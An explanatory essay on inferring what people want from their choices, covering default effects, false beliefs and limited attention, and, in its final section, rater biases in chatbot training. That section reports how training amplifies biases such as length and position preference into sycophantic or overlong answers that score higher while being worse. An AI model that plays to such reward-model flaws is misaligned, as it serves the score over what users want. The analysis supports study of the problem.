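Iris's employer renews her in health plan A every year unless she asks for plan B. Plan B would leave her $500 a year better off, but she stays in A. At least four things other than a preference for A could explain this, but an observer who takes it as a free choice between the two plans concludes that A is worth more to her.

If she would pay $600 to avoid the paperwork of switching and plans to leave the job in a year, she is right to stay in A, because avoiding the paperwork is worth more to her than the savings. Leaving her in A is therefore correct, even though the observer wrongly infers that she prefers the plan itself. The error harms her only if she starts a new job where both plans require the same paperwork, because a system acting on the inferred preference would then put her in A.

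She may never have opened the renewal letter. Her staying then says nothing about either plan, and the observer is wrong from the start.

She may take the default as advice and assume that her employer picked A because it suits most people. Her choice is then only as good a guide to what suits her as her employer's judgement, and the employer may have picked A because it is cheap for the company.

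Finally, she may be loss averse. Suppose B saves her $1,500 in premiums but offers a narrower choice of doctors, which she values at $1,000 less. If losses count double, the narrower choice feels like losing $2,000, so she stays with her current plan. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether she would still mind that much after switching or would soon get used to it.

All four explanations predict that Iris stays in A, but their predictions differ when something changes. In the table, she hears about the lottery and the paperwork only through the renewal letter.

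| Why Iris is in plan A | She must tick A or B | The letter says the employer picked the default by lottery | The letter offers to do the paperwork for her | New job, no current plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A really suits her better | A | A | A | A |
| Switching costs | A | A | B | B |
| Inattention | B | A | A | B |
| Default taken as advice | A | B | A | B |
| Loss aversion | A | A | A | B |

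Switching costs justify one year of inertia more easily than ten. Iris would do the paperwork once but save $500 every year, so if she stays for five years she gives up $2,500 to avoid $600 worth of trouble. Present bias can produce this result. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2000) describes a model by Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin in which a naive person always intends to switch tomorrow and never does.

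### Experiments with a hypothetical inheritance

Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave questionnaires to 486 students to find out whether the bias exists without switching costs. One question asked how to invest an inheritance. In the neutral version, the student inherited cash and chose among options such as moderate-risk shares and government bonds. In the other versions, much of the money was already in one of these investments, and the student could keep it there or move it at insignificant cost. Each student saw only one version.

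Over all the questions of this kind, the results fitted two simple equations:

share choosing an option when it is the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83 × its share in the neutral version

share choosing it when another option is the status quo = 0.83 × its share in the neutral version

People behave as though 17% of them kept the status quo and the rest chose as they would have anyway. With two options, an observer who saw only the status quo version would misidentify the favourite if between 40% and 50% of people would choose the status quo option on neutral terms. With four options, the mistake can be much bigger. An option that only 10% would choose on neutral terms gets 25.3% when it is the status quo, narrowly beating three others that would each get 30% on neutral terms.

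When people choose an amount, their answers move only part of the way toward the status quo. Students deciding how much water a town should get in a drought allocated an average of 153,000 acre-feet when the last allocation was 100,000, and 200,000 when it was 300,000. Raising the last allocation by 200,000 acre-feet therefore raised the average answer by 47,000, about a quarter as much.

Several of the questions, such as one about the colour of a car, did not mention gains or losses, so Samuelson and Zeckhauser conclude that loss aversion can't be the only cause of the bias. The choices were hypothetical, but the main finding has held up fairly well. *Revisiting status quo bias* repeated four of the questions in two experiments with just over 300 people each, and found strong support for the bias in three of the four.

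The size of the default effect varies widely between settings. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies of defaults. A summary from Columbia Business School gives their average effect as 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations. If two options are equally popular, an effect of 0.68 means that about 63% of people choose an option when it is the default and 37% when the other one is. But according to *The Limits of Defaults* (2021), the individual results ranged from −0.5, where the default made people less likely to choose an option, to 2, and differences between the studies did not explain most of this spread. Later research has tended to find smaller and less consistent effects. In one policy study, making donation the default didn't increase donations.

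The average effect may also be too high if journals were less likely to publish studies that found none. An observer therefore can't correct for a default by subtracting a standard amount, and has to measure its effect in each setting.

### Pensions that start by themselves

Madrian and Shea studied a large American company that changed the default in its 401(k), an employer's retirement savings plan. Until April 1998, employees had to sign up. After that, the company enrolled new employees automatically, put 3% of their pay into the plan and invested it all in a money market fund, which has low risk and low returns. These employees could opt out or change the settings at any time.

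Among employees who had been at the company for 3 to 15 months, 37% joined the pension plan when they had to opt in, and 86% took part when they were enrolled automatically. Participation rose from 13% to 80% in the lowest pay band and from 68% to 95% in the highest. An observer who saw only the opt-in figures would have concluded that most low-paid staff didn't want to save.

Of the employees hired under the new rules, 61% kept all the default settings, a combination that only 1% of earlier employees had chosen. Some of them would have saved more without the defaults. Madrian and Shea estimate that about 12% of the new employees were saving 3% of their pay but would have joined the plan at a different rate on their own. Before the change, three quarters of those who joined chose 6% or more.

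The different parts of this behaviour seem to have different causes. Madrian and Shea think that most of the extra participants wanted a pension and had been putting off the paperwork. Under the old rules, people were more likely to participate the longer they had worked there. Under the new ones, about 15% opted out in the first month and hardly anyone did so later, though opting out was easy. This is reasonable but not conclusive evidence, since people who kept putting off opting out would also have stayed in.

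The choice of fund looks more like a mix of inattention and perceived advice. The share of new employees who were in the plan and had changed at least one setting rose from 7% to 37% over 15 months, so many who still had the default settings probably hadn't got round to changing them. But longer-serving employees who signed up after automatic enrolment began were also unusually likely to pick the money market fund. The company never enrolled them automatically and they had to choose a fund themselves, so inertia can't explain their choice. Madrian and Shea conclude that these employees took the default for new colleagues as the company's recommendation.

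### Health plans that renew by themselves

Only about 3% of Harvard's employees changed their health plan in a typical year. Samuelson and Zeckhauser point out that this alone is not evidence of bias, because people who like their plan also keep it. They therefore compared long-serving employees with new ones, who had no existing plan to keep. Among those aged 32 to 41, 33% of the long-serving employees had the traditional Blue Cross plan, but only 12% of the new ones chose it. The other age groups showed similar gaps.

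Some of this inertia may have been sensible. When Blue Cross introduced a cheaper version of its plan that still let members choose their own doctors, 466 people moved to it from the standard plan within a year. Far fewer moved to rival plans, where they might have had to find a new doctor.

Handel (2014), in *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets*, had a better opportunity to separate inertia from preference. He followed the health plan choices of about 8,000 employees at a large American firm for six years. Midway through, the firm replaced most of its plans and required everyone to make an active choice. In later years, employees' plans renewed by default, while prices changed a great deal.

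When the extra cost of comprehensive cover rose by $2,000, that year's new employees were much less likely to choose it. Employees who had joined a year earlier but were otherwise almost identical often kept it. Handel estimates that inertia cost employees an average of $2,032 a year. An observer who ignored inertia would conclude that the employees who stayed strongly preferred their old plans.

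The estimate doesn't show how much of this inertia was a mistake, because Handel counts both failing to reconsider and the trouble of switching. If avoiding the switch was worth $2,032 to the employees, they lost nothing by staying, but that is a lot of money to give up to avoid paperwork.

Even a system that inferred everyone's preferences correctly could make people worse off by acting on all those preferences at once. Handel estimates that removing three quarters of the inertia at this firm would drive healthy people out of comprehensive cover, raise its price, and cause an overall loss equal to 8% of premiums. But the result depends on the market. *Inertia, Market Power, and Adverse Selection in Health Insurance* finds that eliminating inertia on California's health exchange would lower average premiums by 13.2%.

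### What two defaults reveal

Suppose a large employer offers plans A and B. When A is the default, 80% of employees end up in A. When B is the default, 40% end up in A. An observer who saw only the first arrangement would infer that 80% prefer A, and one who saw only the second would infer that 60% prefer B. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the first observer would estimate that A's utility is 1.39 higher than B's, and the second that B's is 0.41 higher than A's.

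An observer who sees choices under both defaults can infer more, as long as nobody rejects a plan just because it is the default. The 40% who end up in A when B is the default must want A, and the 20% who end up in B when A is the default must want B. The remaining 40% keep whichever plan is the default.

| Employees | Share | When A is the default | When B is the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A regardless | 40% | A | A |
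| Choose B regardless | 20% | B | B |
| Follow the default | 40% | A | B |

Among the consistent choosers, who would make the same choice under either default, A leads by two to one. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, give the general formula:

share of consistent choosers who prefer A = (share choosing A when B is the default) ÷ (share choosing A when B is the default + share choosing B when A is the default)

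Here the result is 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.2) = 67%. The observer doesn't need to see anyone choose twice or know who the consistent choosers are.

The formula also works on Samuelson and Zeckhauser's experiment, where the neutral version shows what people choose without a status quo. If half choose an option in the neutral version, the fitted equations predict that 58.5% will choose it when it is the status quo and 41.5% when another option is. The formula recovers the neutral share from these two figures, as 0.415 ÷ (0.415 + 0.415) = 50%, and it recovers any other neutral share exactly too.

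The observer learns much more about an individual employee from a choice against the default than from one that agrees with it. If Iris is in A when B is the default, she wants A. If she is in A when A is the default, there is an even chance that she is one of the employees who follow the default.

### Four assumptions

Goldin and Reck's method needs four assumptions. The first is that the default doesn't change which option people would rather end up with, and whether this holds depends on why people stick with the default. It holds if they are inattentive or find switching a bother. It may not hold if they take the default as advice, because someone who trusts the employer may want A when the employer recommends A, and B when it recommends B. Goldin and Reck think this is unlikely for the pension plan, since longer-serving employees didn't move their contributions to the new default rate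 of 3%. Madrian and Shea's evidence that employees took the default as advice concerns their choice of fund rather than their contribution rate, so both papers could be right.

The second assumption is that the people who face one default are like those who face the other. Random assignment ensures this on average. If the employer instead changes the default one year, the observer has to check that the employees hired before and after the change are similar.

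The third assumption is that consistent choosers want what they choose. This fails if a second bias affects them under both defaults. Dana's present bias, for example, might make her decline a pension whichever option was the default. The method would count her as someone who doesn't want a pension, because it corrects only for the effect of the default.

The fourth assumption is that nobody always rejects the default. Suppose 10% of employees do. Then only 30% want A regardless of the default and 10% want B regardless, so A's true share among consistent choosers is 75%. Employees who always reject the default add equally to the counts for A and B, which pulls the formula's estimate towards one half. The 67% is therefore a lower limit, and the observer still correctly identifies A as the plan most consistent choosers prefer.

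### What the followers want

The two-to-one lead leaves out the 40% of employees who follow the default, the people whose outcome depends on which option is the default. Between 40% and 80% of all employees want A, depending on how many of the default followers do. To narrow this range, an observer has to learn how following the default is related to what people want. Goldin and Reck describe several ways to do so.

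The simplest way to infer what people who keep a default want is to assume that they want the same things as everyone else, but this is often false. An observer can instead compare them with similar people.

| | In A when A is the default | In A when B is the default | Follow the default | Consistent choosers who prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced staff | 85% | 65% | 20% | 81% |
| New staff | 75% | 15% | 60% | 38% |

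The groups together give the original 80% and 40%, but three quarters of the followers are new staff, who lean towards B. If followers have the same preferences as the consistent choosers in their own group, 48% of followers prefer A, and the share of all employees who prefer A is 59% instead of 67%.

Another way is to change how easily the default sways people without changing what they want. Suppose the employer shortens the form, and now 70% of employees end up in A when A is the default and 45% end up in A when B is the default. The share who follow the default has fallen from 40% to 25%. Of the 15% who now choose for themselves, 5 points went to A and 10 to B, so they prefer B by two to one, whereas the original consistent choosers preferred A by two to one. The observer still doesn't know what the 25% who follow the default prefer.

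An observer can also rely on a theory of why people follow defaults. If they do so because they have little at stake, many of them will be close to indifferent, and their preferences will be more evenly split than those of people who bother to choose.

Goldin and Reck applied these ideas to the pension plan that Madrian and Shea had studied. In their sample of 9,887 employees, 49.1% took part when they had to sign up and 85.9% when the company enrolled them automatically. It follows that 63.2% were consistent choosers, and 77.7% of those preferred to take part. Any estimate of the share of all employees who preferred to take part depends on what the observer assumes about the other 36.8%.

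| Assumption about employees who follow the default | Followers who prefer to take part | All employees who prefer to take part |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 100% | 49 to 86% |
| They want the same as consistent choosers | 78% | 78% |
| They want the same as consistent choosers of similar pay, age, sex and race | 71% | 75% |
| Within each such group, they follow because little is at stake | 56% | 69% |

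The second row is hard to believe because the best-paid employees were about 40 percentage points more likely than the worst-paid to choose consistently. Among employees who did choose consistently, the best-paid were also about 40 points more likely to prefer the pension. The last two rows differ by only 6 points for employees as a whole, which is reassuring, but by 15 points for the followers.

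The inferred preferences also make sense. Groups whose members often left within two years, before they could keep the employer's contributions, were less likely to want the pension. Leaving that early is a good reason not to join, though young and low-paid employees may also have declined because of present bias.

### When the default does no harm

If the employer gives each new employee a default at random, an observer who ignores defaults will see 60% in A, made up of the 40% who want it and half of the 40% who follow the default. Random defaults add the same amount to each plan, so the plan that leads among the consistent choosers still leads, but by a smaller margin. Goldin and Reck note that this could matter in a referendum that needs more than a simple majority, if its wording sways some voters. In this example, the ranking is also correct for all employees unless fewer than a quarter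 of the followers want A. An observer who records each person's default can also recover the two-to-one lead among the consistent choosers.

Requiring an active choice can reveal even more. Suppose the form has no default and 55% choose A. Since 40% of employees would choose A under any default, the other 15 points must come from the followers, so 37.5% of them want A. This inference holds only if people think about a choice they would rather have avoided. If someone ticks the first box just to get rid of the form, that box is acting as a default.

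When everyone has the same default, more data doesn't show how many people prefer it. With a hundred employees, the estimated share in plan A would be 80%, give or take 8 points, and with a million, the margin would be less than a tenth of a point. But even a million choices would show only that at least 20% want B, so the share who want A could be anything up to 80%. If the employer had happened to make B the default, the observer would be just as certain of the opposite ranking.

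A program that sets the defaults for the choices it learns from can keep mistaking the default's effect for a preference. For example, it might set the default each month to whichever plan most new employees took the month before. If it starts with A, 80% take A and it keeps A. If it starts with B, 60% take B and it keeps B. Either way, each month's data seem to confirm the last month's. Giving the other default to 1,000 employees chosen at random would expose the problem, because the share taking A would differ by about 40 points between them and everyone else.

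## False beliefs and limited attention

Iris may have kept her health plan only because she never opened the letter. Other people weigh their options carefully but are wrong about a fact. An observer who assumes that people see the world as it is will mistake the effects of such errors for preferences.

### A walk to a closed shop

Jonas wants lunch. A café is 4 steps away. A noodle shop is 6 steps away in another direction, and the café is 4 steps from there. He values noodles at 9 and a café meal at 6, and each step he walks subtracts 0.2. The noodle shop has closed down, but he doesn't know that. He expects 9 − 1.2 = 7.8 from the noodle shop and 6 − 0.8 = 5.2 from the café, so he walks to the noodle shop, finds it closed, and goes on to the café. He ends up with 6 − 2 = 4.

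An observer who assumes that Jonas knew about the closure sees him take 10 steps to a café that was 4 steps away. Suppose the observer starts out thinking it equally likely that each step lowers or raises Jonas's utility by 0.2. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the long route has a probability of 0.23 if he dislikes walking and 0.77 if he enjoys it. The observer is now 77% sure that Jonas likes the walk, and has missed that he likes noodles. A system acting on that conclusion would send him the long way round every day, leaving him 1.2 worse off each time.

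An observer who allows for a false belief must infer both what Jonas believes and how much he likes noodles. The more Jonas doubts that the shop is open, the more he must like noodles to go and look.

| Chance Jonas gives to the shop being open | Noodles must be worth more than |
|---|---|
| 100% | 6.4 |
| 85% | 6.6 |
| 50% | 7.6 |
| 15% | 13.2 |

Evans and colleagues found this pattern in their example of a closed noodle shop. If the walker was confident that the shop was open, the model inferred a liking for noodles. If not, the value of noodles made no difference to how well the model explained the walk. Rawat and Rust describe a wider family of models, called Bayesian Theory of Mind, that treat people as planners whose beliefs may be false. They also mention models of rational inattention, in which finding out about the situation takes effort. If phoning ahead is enough trouble, Jonas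 may be right to go without checking.

His next lunch will help settle the matter, because someone who enjoys the walk will take it again, while Jonas will go straight to the café. But some false beliefs keep people from finding evidence against them. If the noodle shop were open and Jonas believed it had closed, he would go to the café every day and never pass the shop. This error is catastrophic because the observer would become more and more certain that he prefers café food.

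The observer can also be wrong. Perhaps the noodle shop has reopened and only Jonas has heard. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) analyses the observer's mistakes and shows that they add a term to the error in the inferred reward, on top of the usual error from limited data.

Being unsure of a fact does much less damage to preference inference than being wrong about it. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studied yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty and found that more uncertainty makes preferences easier to identify. Suppose a doctor treats patients whenever the chance of a certain illness is above 20%. She must think that missing a case is four times as bad as treating someone needlessly. If she always knew who was ill, she would treat exactly those patients however she compared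 the two mistakes, so an observer would learn nothing about that comparison. But if she believes the chance is 20% when it is really 5%, an observer who uses the correct figure concludes that she thinks a missed case is 19 times as bad.

### Optimism, illusion of control and bad physics

Optimism means overestimating the probability of good outcomes, and pessimism means overestimating the probability of bad ones. These biases, and the illusion of control over chance events, don't affect a choice between guaranteed outcomes, because there are no probabilities to misjudge.

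False beliefs are also harmless for comparing options whose chances a person overestimates by the same factor. If two shops are each open 60% of the time and Jonas thinks both are open 90% of the time, he still goes to the one he likes better. But he overrates both compared with a café that never closes. An observer who assumes Jonas knows the real chance will overestimate the value of the meal by a factor of 1.5, the same kind of error as with the ticket at the yellow light.

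Under Chan and colleagues' formula for illusion of control, the observer overestimates the prize when success is likely and underestimates it when success is unlikely. With n = 2, which squares each probability before rescaling, a 70% chance of success feels like 84%, so the observer overestimates the prize by 21%. A stronger bias can't raise that overestimate above 43%, because the perceived chance can't exceed 100%. With n = 2, a 30% chance feels like 16%, so the observer puts the prize at about half its true value. As n grows, that estimate falls towards zero.

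Optimism can make a person rank a worse option above a better one. Under Chan and colleagues' formula for optimism with ω = 1, an optimist offered a coin flip between 4 and 0 is 98% sure of getting the 4, so she values the flip at 3.93. If the flip is between 4 and 3, the outcomes are closer in value, so she gives the 4 only a 73% chance and values the flip at 3.73. She therefore takes the first flip, although it is worth 2 on average and the second is worth 3.5. Since both flips include a 4, an observer who assumes she knows the odds must conclude that she prefers 0 to 3. With milder optimism, ω = 0.5, she ranks the flips correctly. The reversal may come from the formula and not occur in real optimists, but it would help to explain why Ghosal and colleagues could not treat simulated optimism as noise, since noise alone never makes someone more likely to choose the worse option.

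*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) cites a classic finding that people ignore or underestimate inertia when they predict a projectile's path. A driver who makes this mistake on an icy road might brake late and stop two metres past a parking space. An observer who assumes she stopped where she meant to will place her preferred spot two metres too far along. The observer's error is always the size of the overshoot. Confusing the controls is worse. If someone thinks a button moves her left when it moves her right, every attempt to reach something on the left makes her appear to want whatever is on the right.

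Hong and colleagues' bound on the error from wrong dynamics suggests that small misjudgements like the overshoot do little harm, but Skalse and Abate showed that this conclusion depends on knowing a good deal about the rewards in advance.

### Learning what a player thinks the controls do

Reddy and colleagues developed a way to infer a person's internal dynamics, which are the person's beliefs about what each action will lead to. The method starts with recordings of the person doing tasks whose rewards are known. For each candidate set of beliefs, it calculates the value of every action under the known reward and uses the Boltzmann formula to turn those values into probabilities. It picks the beliefs that make the recorded actions most likely, then uses them to interpret the person's actions in tasks where the reward is unknown.

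Observing a player on one known task is not enough to infer what they believe the buttons do. If the player always heads for the same target, the belief that every button leads straight to that target would explain any sequence of button presses. Watching the player aim for several targets rules this out. Reddy and colleagues also tried assuming that the effect a player expects from one button is the real effect of another. This helped when the confusion was the same everywhere, but had mixed effects when it varied from place to place.

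They tested the method on simulated players who had the four direction buttons mixed up, in a 7 by 7 grid where any square could be the target. Standard IRL, which assumed the players understood the buttons, could not learn their rewards. With the inferred beliefs added, it learned the rewards accurately. A method that inferred beliefs and rewards at the same time did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method. In another simulation, a player thought the arrow keys set an object's speed when they really set its acceleration, so the object swung back and forth around the target or flew out of bounds. The two-stage method correctly inferred that this player did not expect the object to have inertia.

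The next test used 12 people and Lunar Lander, the game from Hong and colleagues' experiment. Each person played 45 rounds without help and 45 with it, spread over nine landing sites. The program compared the unaided rounds with 100 random settings of the game's physics and found that people played as though the game ran more slowly than it did. To help a player, it worked out where the player expected a key press to send the craft, then fired whichever thruster would send it there in the real game. This required no information about the player's goal.

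With help, people landed successfully more often and crashed less often, and both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.0001). They also took 84 actions a minute instead of 18. On a seven-point scale, agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Agreement with "My actions were carried out" rose only from 4.83 to 5.50, which was not statistically significant. Even without help, players knew that the keys did something, but it was often not what they intended. The program used beliefs learned from earlier participants. Refitting those beliefs to each player's own rounds gave the same result, so the players seem to have shared the same misconception.

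But the experiment doesn't prove that the players had a false belief. Someone who understands the game perfectly but reacts slowly would also play as though it ran more slowly, and might do better with help that cut the craft's average speed by 30%. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may know the real rules but plan with simpler ones because the real ones are too hard to use. An observer could model all these players in the same way, but telling them the game's true speed would help only those who had it wrong. The experiment also measured how much the help improved play, and only the simulations tested whether the method recovers what a person wants.

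### Options the person never considered

A person with no false beliefs can still overlook something. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she notices only its flashy packaging. A cheaper, fuller packet is on the same shelf. A robot that assumes she compared the two infers that she prefers flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

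A person's choice set is the set of options they choose from. Freedman and colleagues simulated people who demonstrated a route across a grid with patches of lava, and gave the observer a wrong idea of which routes the person had considered. They ran 24 tests for each of five kinds of mismatch. For every kind, the observer's mistake caused no loss in the typical test, but the average loss differed widely between kinds. The table shows the loss relative to an observer who knew the right choice set, on a scale where reaching the goal was worth 2. A negative loss means that the mistake helped.

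| Did the person consider the best route? | Choice set the observer assumed | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too small | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too large | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some routes missing, others added | −0.001 |
| No | Too large | 0.23 |
| No | Some routes missing, others added | 2.06 |

The top two rows cancel exactly, and Freedman and colleagues proved that this happens whenever the person would make the same choice from either of two sets. If the observer loses by assuming the small set when the large one is right, it gains the same amount by assuming the large set when the small one is right. The average loss is therefore zero when both situations are equally common. But the errors don't cancel if the observer always errs in the same direction.

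The losses in the bottom row are so large because the person's choice can be the worst of the options the observer thinks they considered. Suppose Kate values a large plain packet at 5, a flashy one at 3 and a stale one at 1. She notices only the flashy and stale packets, and buys the flashy one. An observer who assumes she saw all three is wrong about the plain packet but correctly infers that she prefers flashy to stale. An observer who assumes she saw only the flashy and plain packets makes just one inference, that she prefers flashy to plain, and it is false. In the lava experiment, a simulated person chose the better of two terrible routes. The observer assumed the person had considered shorter routes with less lava, left out the route the person had rejected, and inferred that the person preferred a long route through lava. The largest loss of this kind was 24.7, compared with 1.6 when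 the observer's set of options was only too large.

Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest erring on the side of a large choice set. An observer that does this still draws the wrong conclusion about Kate's peanuts, and if she never notices the plain packet, watching a hundred shopping trips will only make it more confident in that conclusion. The loss can also be higher than the average in the table. In one test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because people tend to hear "goal" as "end". The observer assumed that the person had also considered a route that avoided the lava and stopped elsewhere, and lost 0.67. If the choice set is too small, the person may at least reveal the mistake by doing something the observer thought impossible. Freedman and colleagues say a robot should then fall back on some safe behaviour.

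### Estimating what a driver ignores

Instead of guessing what people overlook, an observer can try to infer it. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues do this in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*. They assume that a driver picks a few objects to pay attention to, then plans perfectly as though nothing else were on the road. The probability of picking a particular set of objects is proportional to

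exp(real value of the resulting plan − number of objects + attention biases)

The first two terms describe a sensible driver, who attends to an object only if it matters enough to be worth the effort. The biases are extra weights for each kind of object. A driver from North Dakota may have learned to watch for ice, while one from southern California may tend to ignore it. An observer who doesn't account for attention might infer the Californian likes driving on ice.

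The observer estimates the weights by calculating how likely the recorded driving would be for each set of objects the driver might have attended to, then finding the weights that make the whole record most likely. The researchers first tried this on a grid where drivers earned 100 points for reaching the goal, lost 10 for hitting a cone, lost 100 for hitting a parked car, and slipped sideways 40% of the time on ice. They simulated 1,000 drivers with random weights between −50 and 50, and recorded 125 trips by each.

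The method recovered the weights for ice and cones well, but did worse for parked cars. Under the formula, if overlooking a parked car lowers the value of the plan by 100, attending to it has an advantage of 99 before any bias. A weight of −50 reduces that to 49 and a weight of 50 raises it to 149, but the driver attends to the car almost every time in both cases, so the two weights are hard to tell apart. Overlooking a cone lowers the value by only 10, so a weight below −9 is enough to make the driver more likely to ignore it than attend to it. Biases are therefore hardest to detect for the obstacles that are most dangerous to overlook, although they also affect behaviour least there.

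Banerjee and colleagues then checked whether ordinary IRL could explain a driver who tended to ignore ice. They gave it the true rewards and let it fit a bonus for driving on ice, a further bonus for ice between cones, a level of randomness and a discount factor. The best-fitting model acted more randomly than the real driver and sometimes failed to reach the goal. It also largely avoided the second of two icy patches between cones, while the real driver crossed both about equally often. No combination of these bonuses reproduced the driver's behaviour. An unrestricted reward function could have matched how often the driver took each action in each place, just as the logarithm of the choice probabilities did for Nora. But it would not have shown any better what the driver wanted.

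The last experiment used ten scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded real traffic. The researchers chose scenes with a lot of interaction, such as merging and changing lanes. A trained driving program took the place of one driver and could see only one other vehicle at a time, while the other vehicles followed their recorded paths. Three weights determined which vehicle the program saw, based on where each vehicle was, which way it was heading and whether it was getting closer. For 215 simulated drivers, the method reliably recovered the weights from 80 trips each, or about 12 minutes of driving.

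Twelve minutes of data is encouragingly little, but only the traffic came from humans. The simulated drivers paid attention exactly as the method assumes and never shifted their attention during a trip. The observer also knew the drivers' rewards, so the study shows that an observer can learn what drivers overlook if it already knows what they want. The researchers leave inferring both together to future work.

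### Correcting a belief and correcting a taste

Correcting Jonas's belief seems less contentious than correcting Dana's wish to skip the gym. The noodle shop is either open or closed, and Jonas would like to know which because it helps him get what he already wants. A system can tell him that the shop has closed without assessing what he should eat. Dana's earlier and later selves disagree, and no fact about the gym shows which is right.

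This argument is weaker when the belief is about a probability. Nobody can look up whether a new restaurant will survive its first year. If the owner puts the chance at 80% and the system estimates 30%, the owner may be an optimist, or may have information about the neighbourhood that the system lacks. A system that overrules the owner could replace a true belief with a false one.

Some people would also rather keep a belief than find out whether it is true. Leo is seriously ill and thinks he has a 90% chance of recovery. His doctors put it at 40%, and he has asked them not to discuss it. Suppose his hope is worth 5 to him over the coming months. If hearing the doctors' figure wouldn't change what he does, he would only lose that 5. But suppose he is putting off a visit to his brother until he is better, and never making that visit would be a loss of 20. He has a 60% chance of not recovering,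 so he loses 12 on average by waiting. By his own values, he would be 7 better off knowing.

In the usual human models, a belief matters only because of the choices it leads to, so Leo's hope has no value in itself, and free information can never be expected to leave a person worse off. An observer using one of these models has to treat Leo's refusal to ask as a mistake and will see no reason not to tell him. If the observer instead counts the hope as something Leo values, correcting the belief takes away something he wants and is as contentious as correcting a taste.

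Whether or not anyone tells Leo the real figure, the observer has to take his belief into account. An observer who assumes Leo knows the figure will conclude from the postponed visit that he doesn't much care about seeing his brother.

Leo's refusal isn't conclusive evidence of what he wants either. Perhaps he isn't asking because he is 90% sure the news is good, and he might ask if he knew how likely bad news was. Before they had a prognosis, his doctors could have asked him, without giving anything away, whether he would want to hear bad news that affected his plans.

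## Biases in the ratings used to train AI models

Companies that build chatbots also infer preferences from choices. They show people called raters two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and train the chatbot to give answers that raters would choose. Raters have biases, and training can turn a slight bias in their choices into something the chatbot does almost every time.

### From comparisons to scores

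Developers first fit a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score. The usual method, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), assumes the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(rater chooses A over B) = exp(score of A) ÷ (exp(score of A) + exp(score of B))

This is the Boltzmann model with two options and β = 1. Only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of 0.5 means raters choose the higher-scored answer 62% of the time, and a gap of 2 means they choose it 88% of the time. Developers adjust the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as likely as possible.

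Suppose a rater is comparing two answers, and her good mood makes her judge each one 3 points better than she otherwise would. The gap between them stays the same, so her choice does too. Anything else that affects both answers equally, such as her interest in the topic, also cancels out. These effects don't cancel when she rates a single answer, so a good mood can turn a thumbs down into a thumbs up. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels like these.

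A bias tied to a feature of the answer does not average out over many ratings. Suppose a short answer is better than a long one by 0.5, but each extra word adds 0.01 to the quality Mara perceives. If the long answer has 100 more words, it gains 1 in perceived quality and seems better by 0.5. The bias shifts her from choosing the short answer 62% of the time to choosing the long one 62% of the time. A reward model fitted to her choices scores the long answer 0.5 higher, as though she valued length for its own sake, and more ratings only make that estimate more precise. A weaker bias of 0.004 a word would shrink the short answer's lead to 0.1 without changing the ranking, which flips only when the bias exceeds 0.005 a word.

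### Why training enlarges the error

The simplest way to use a reward model is to have the chatbot write several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose half of the chatbot's answers are like the long one and half are like the short one. The answer kept is then long whenever at least one of the answers is long. This happens 75% of the time with two answers and 99.6% of the time with eight, although Mara chose the long answer only 62% of the time.

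Training can also produce answers unlike any that the raters saw. If each extra word makes an answer 0.005 points worse but Mara's bias adds 0.01 points to its perceived quality, the learnt score rises by 0.005 points per word. An answer with 1,000 extra words would then score 5 points higher even though it is 5 points worse. Mara would probably lose patience with an answer that long, but the reward model can't reflect that unless she has rated such answers.

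Developers usually limit how far training can move a chatbot from its original behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the ideal version of this, in which training multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(strength × score) and then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose long answers score 0.5 higher than short ones. If half the original answers are long, a strength of 1 raises their share to 62% and a strength of 10 raises it to 99.3%. If only one in a thousand is long, the same strengths raise the share to 0.16% and 13%. A learnt bias therefore does the most harm, at first, where the original model is about equally likely to give either kind of answer.

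Horter and colleagues saw a large effect of this kind in an experiment with simulated ratings, where 75% of the ratings favoured a biased answer and 25% favoured the correct one. After standard training on these ratings, models gave the correct answer less than 2% of the time, down from 42% before the training.

### Order of presentation

Suppose a rater, Mara, adds 0.4 to her score for whichever answer she reads first, and answer A is better than answer B by 0.2. If the rating website always shows A second, B appears better by 0.2, and the reward model learns to rank B above A.

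Showing the answers in random order solves this. A wins 65% of the time when it comes first and 45% when it comes second, or 55% overall, which implies a gap of 0.19. As with randomly assigned defaults, the bias only weakens the apparent preference. But a very strong habit can almost hide the preference, since A would win just 50.9% of the time with a bonus of 3. Developers who also record the order can estimate the bonus and recover the full gap.

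AI models that stand in for human raters need the same precaution. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested such judges in several languages and found that they favoured the first answer on every criterion, including truthfulness and safety. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports that order alone decided between 8% and 84% of choices, depending on the judge and the material, with a median of 40%. The effect can also be small. When judges ranked five answers at a time in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), each position came top between 18% and 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected without bias, but the researchers still randomised the order.

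Showing responses in random order protects the ratings from position bias, but the reward model can still be biased by position. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that reward models' results on multiple-choice questions varied by 2 to 28% depending on the position of the answer.

### Length and formatting

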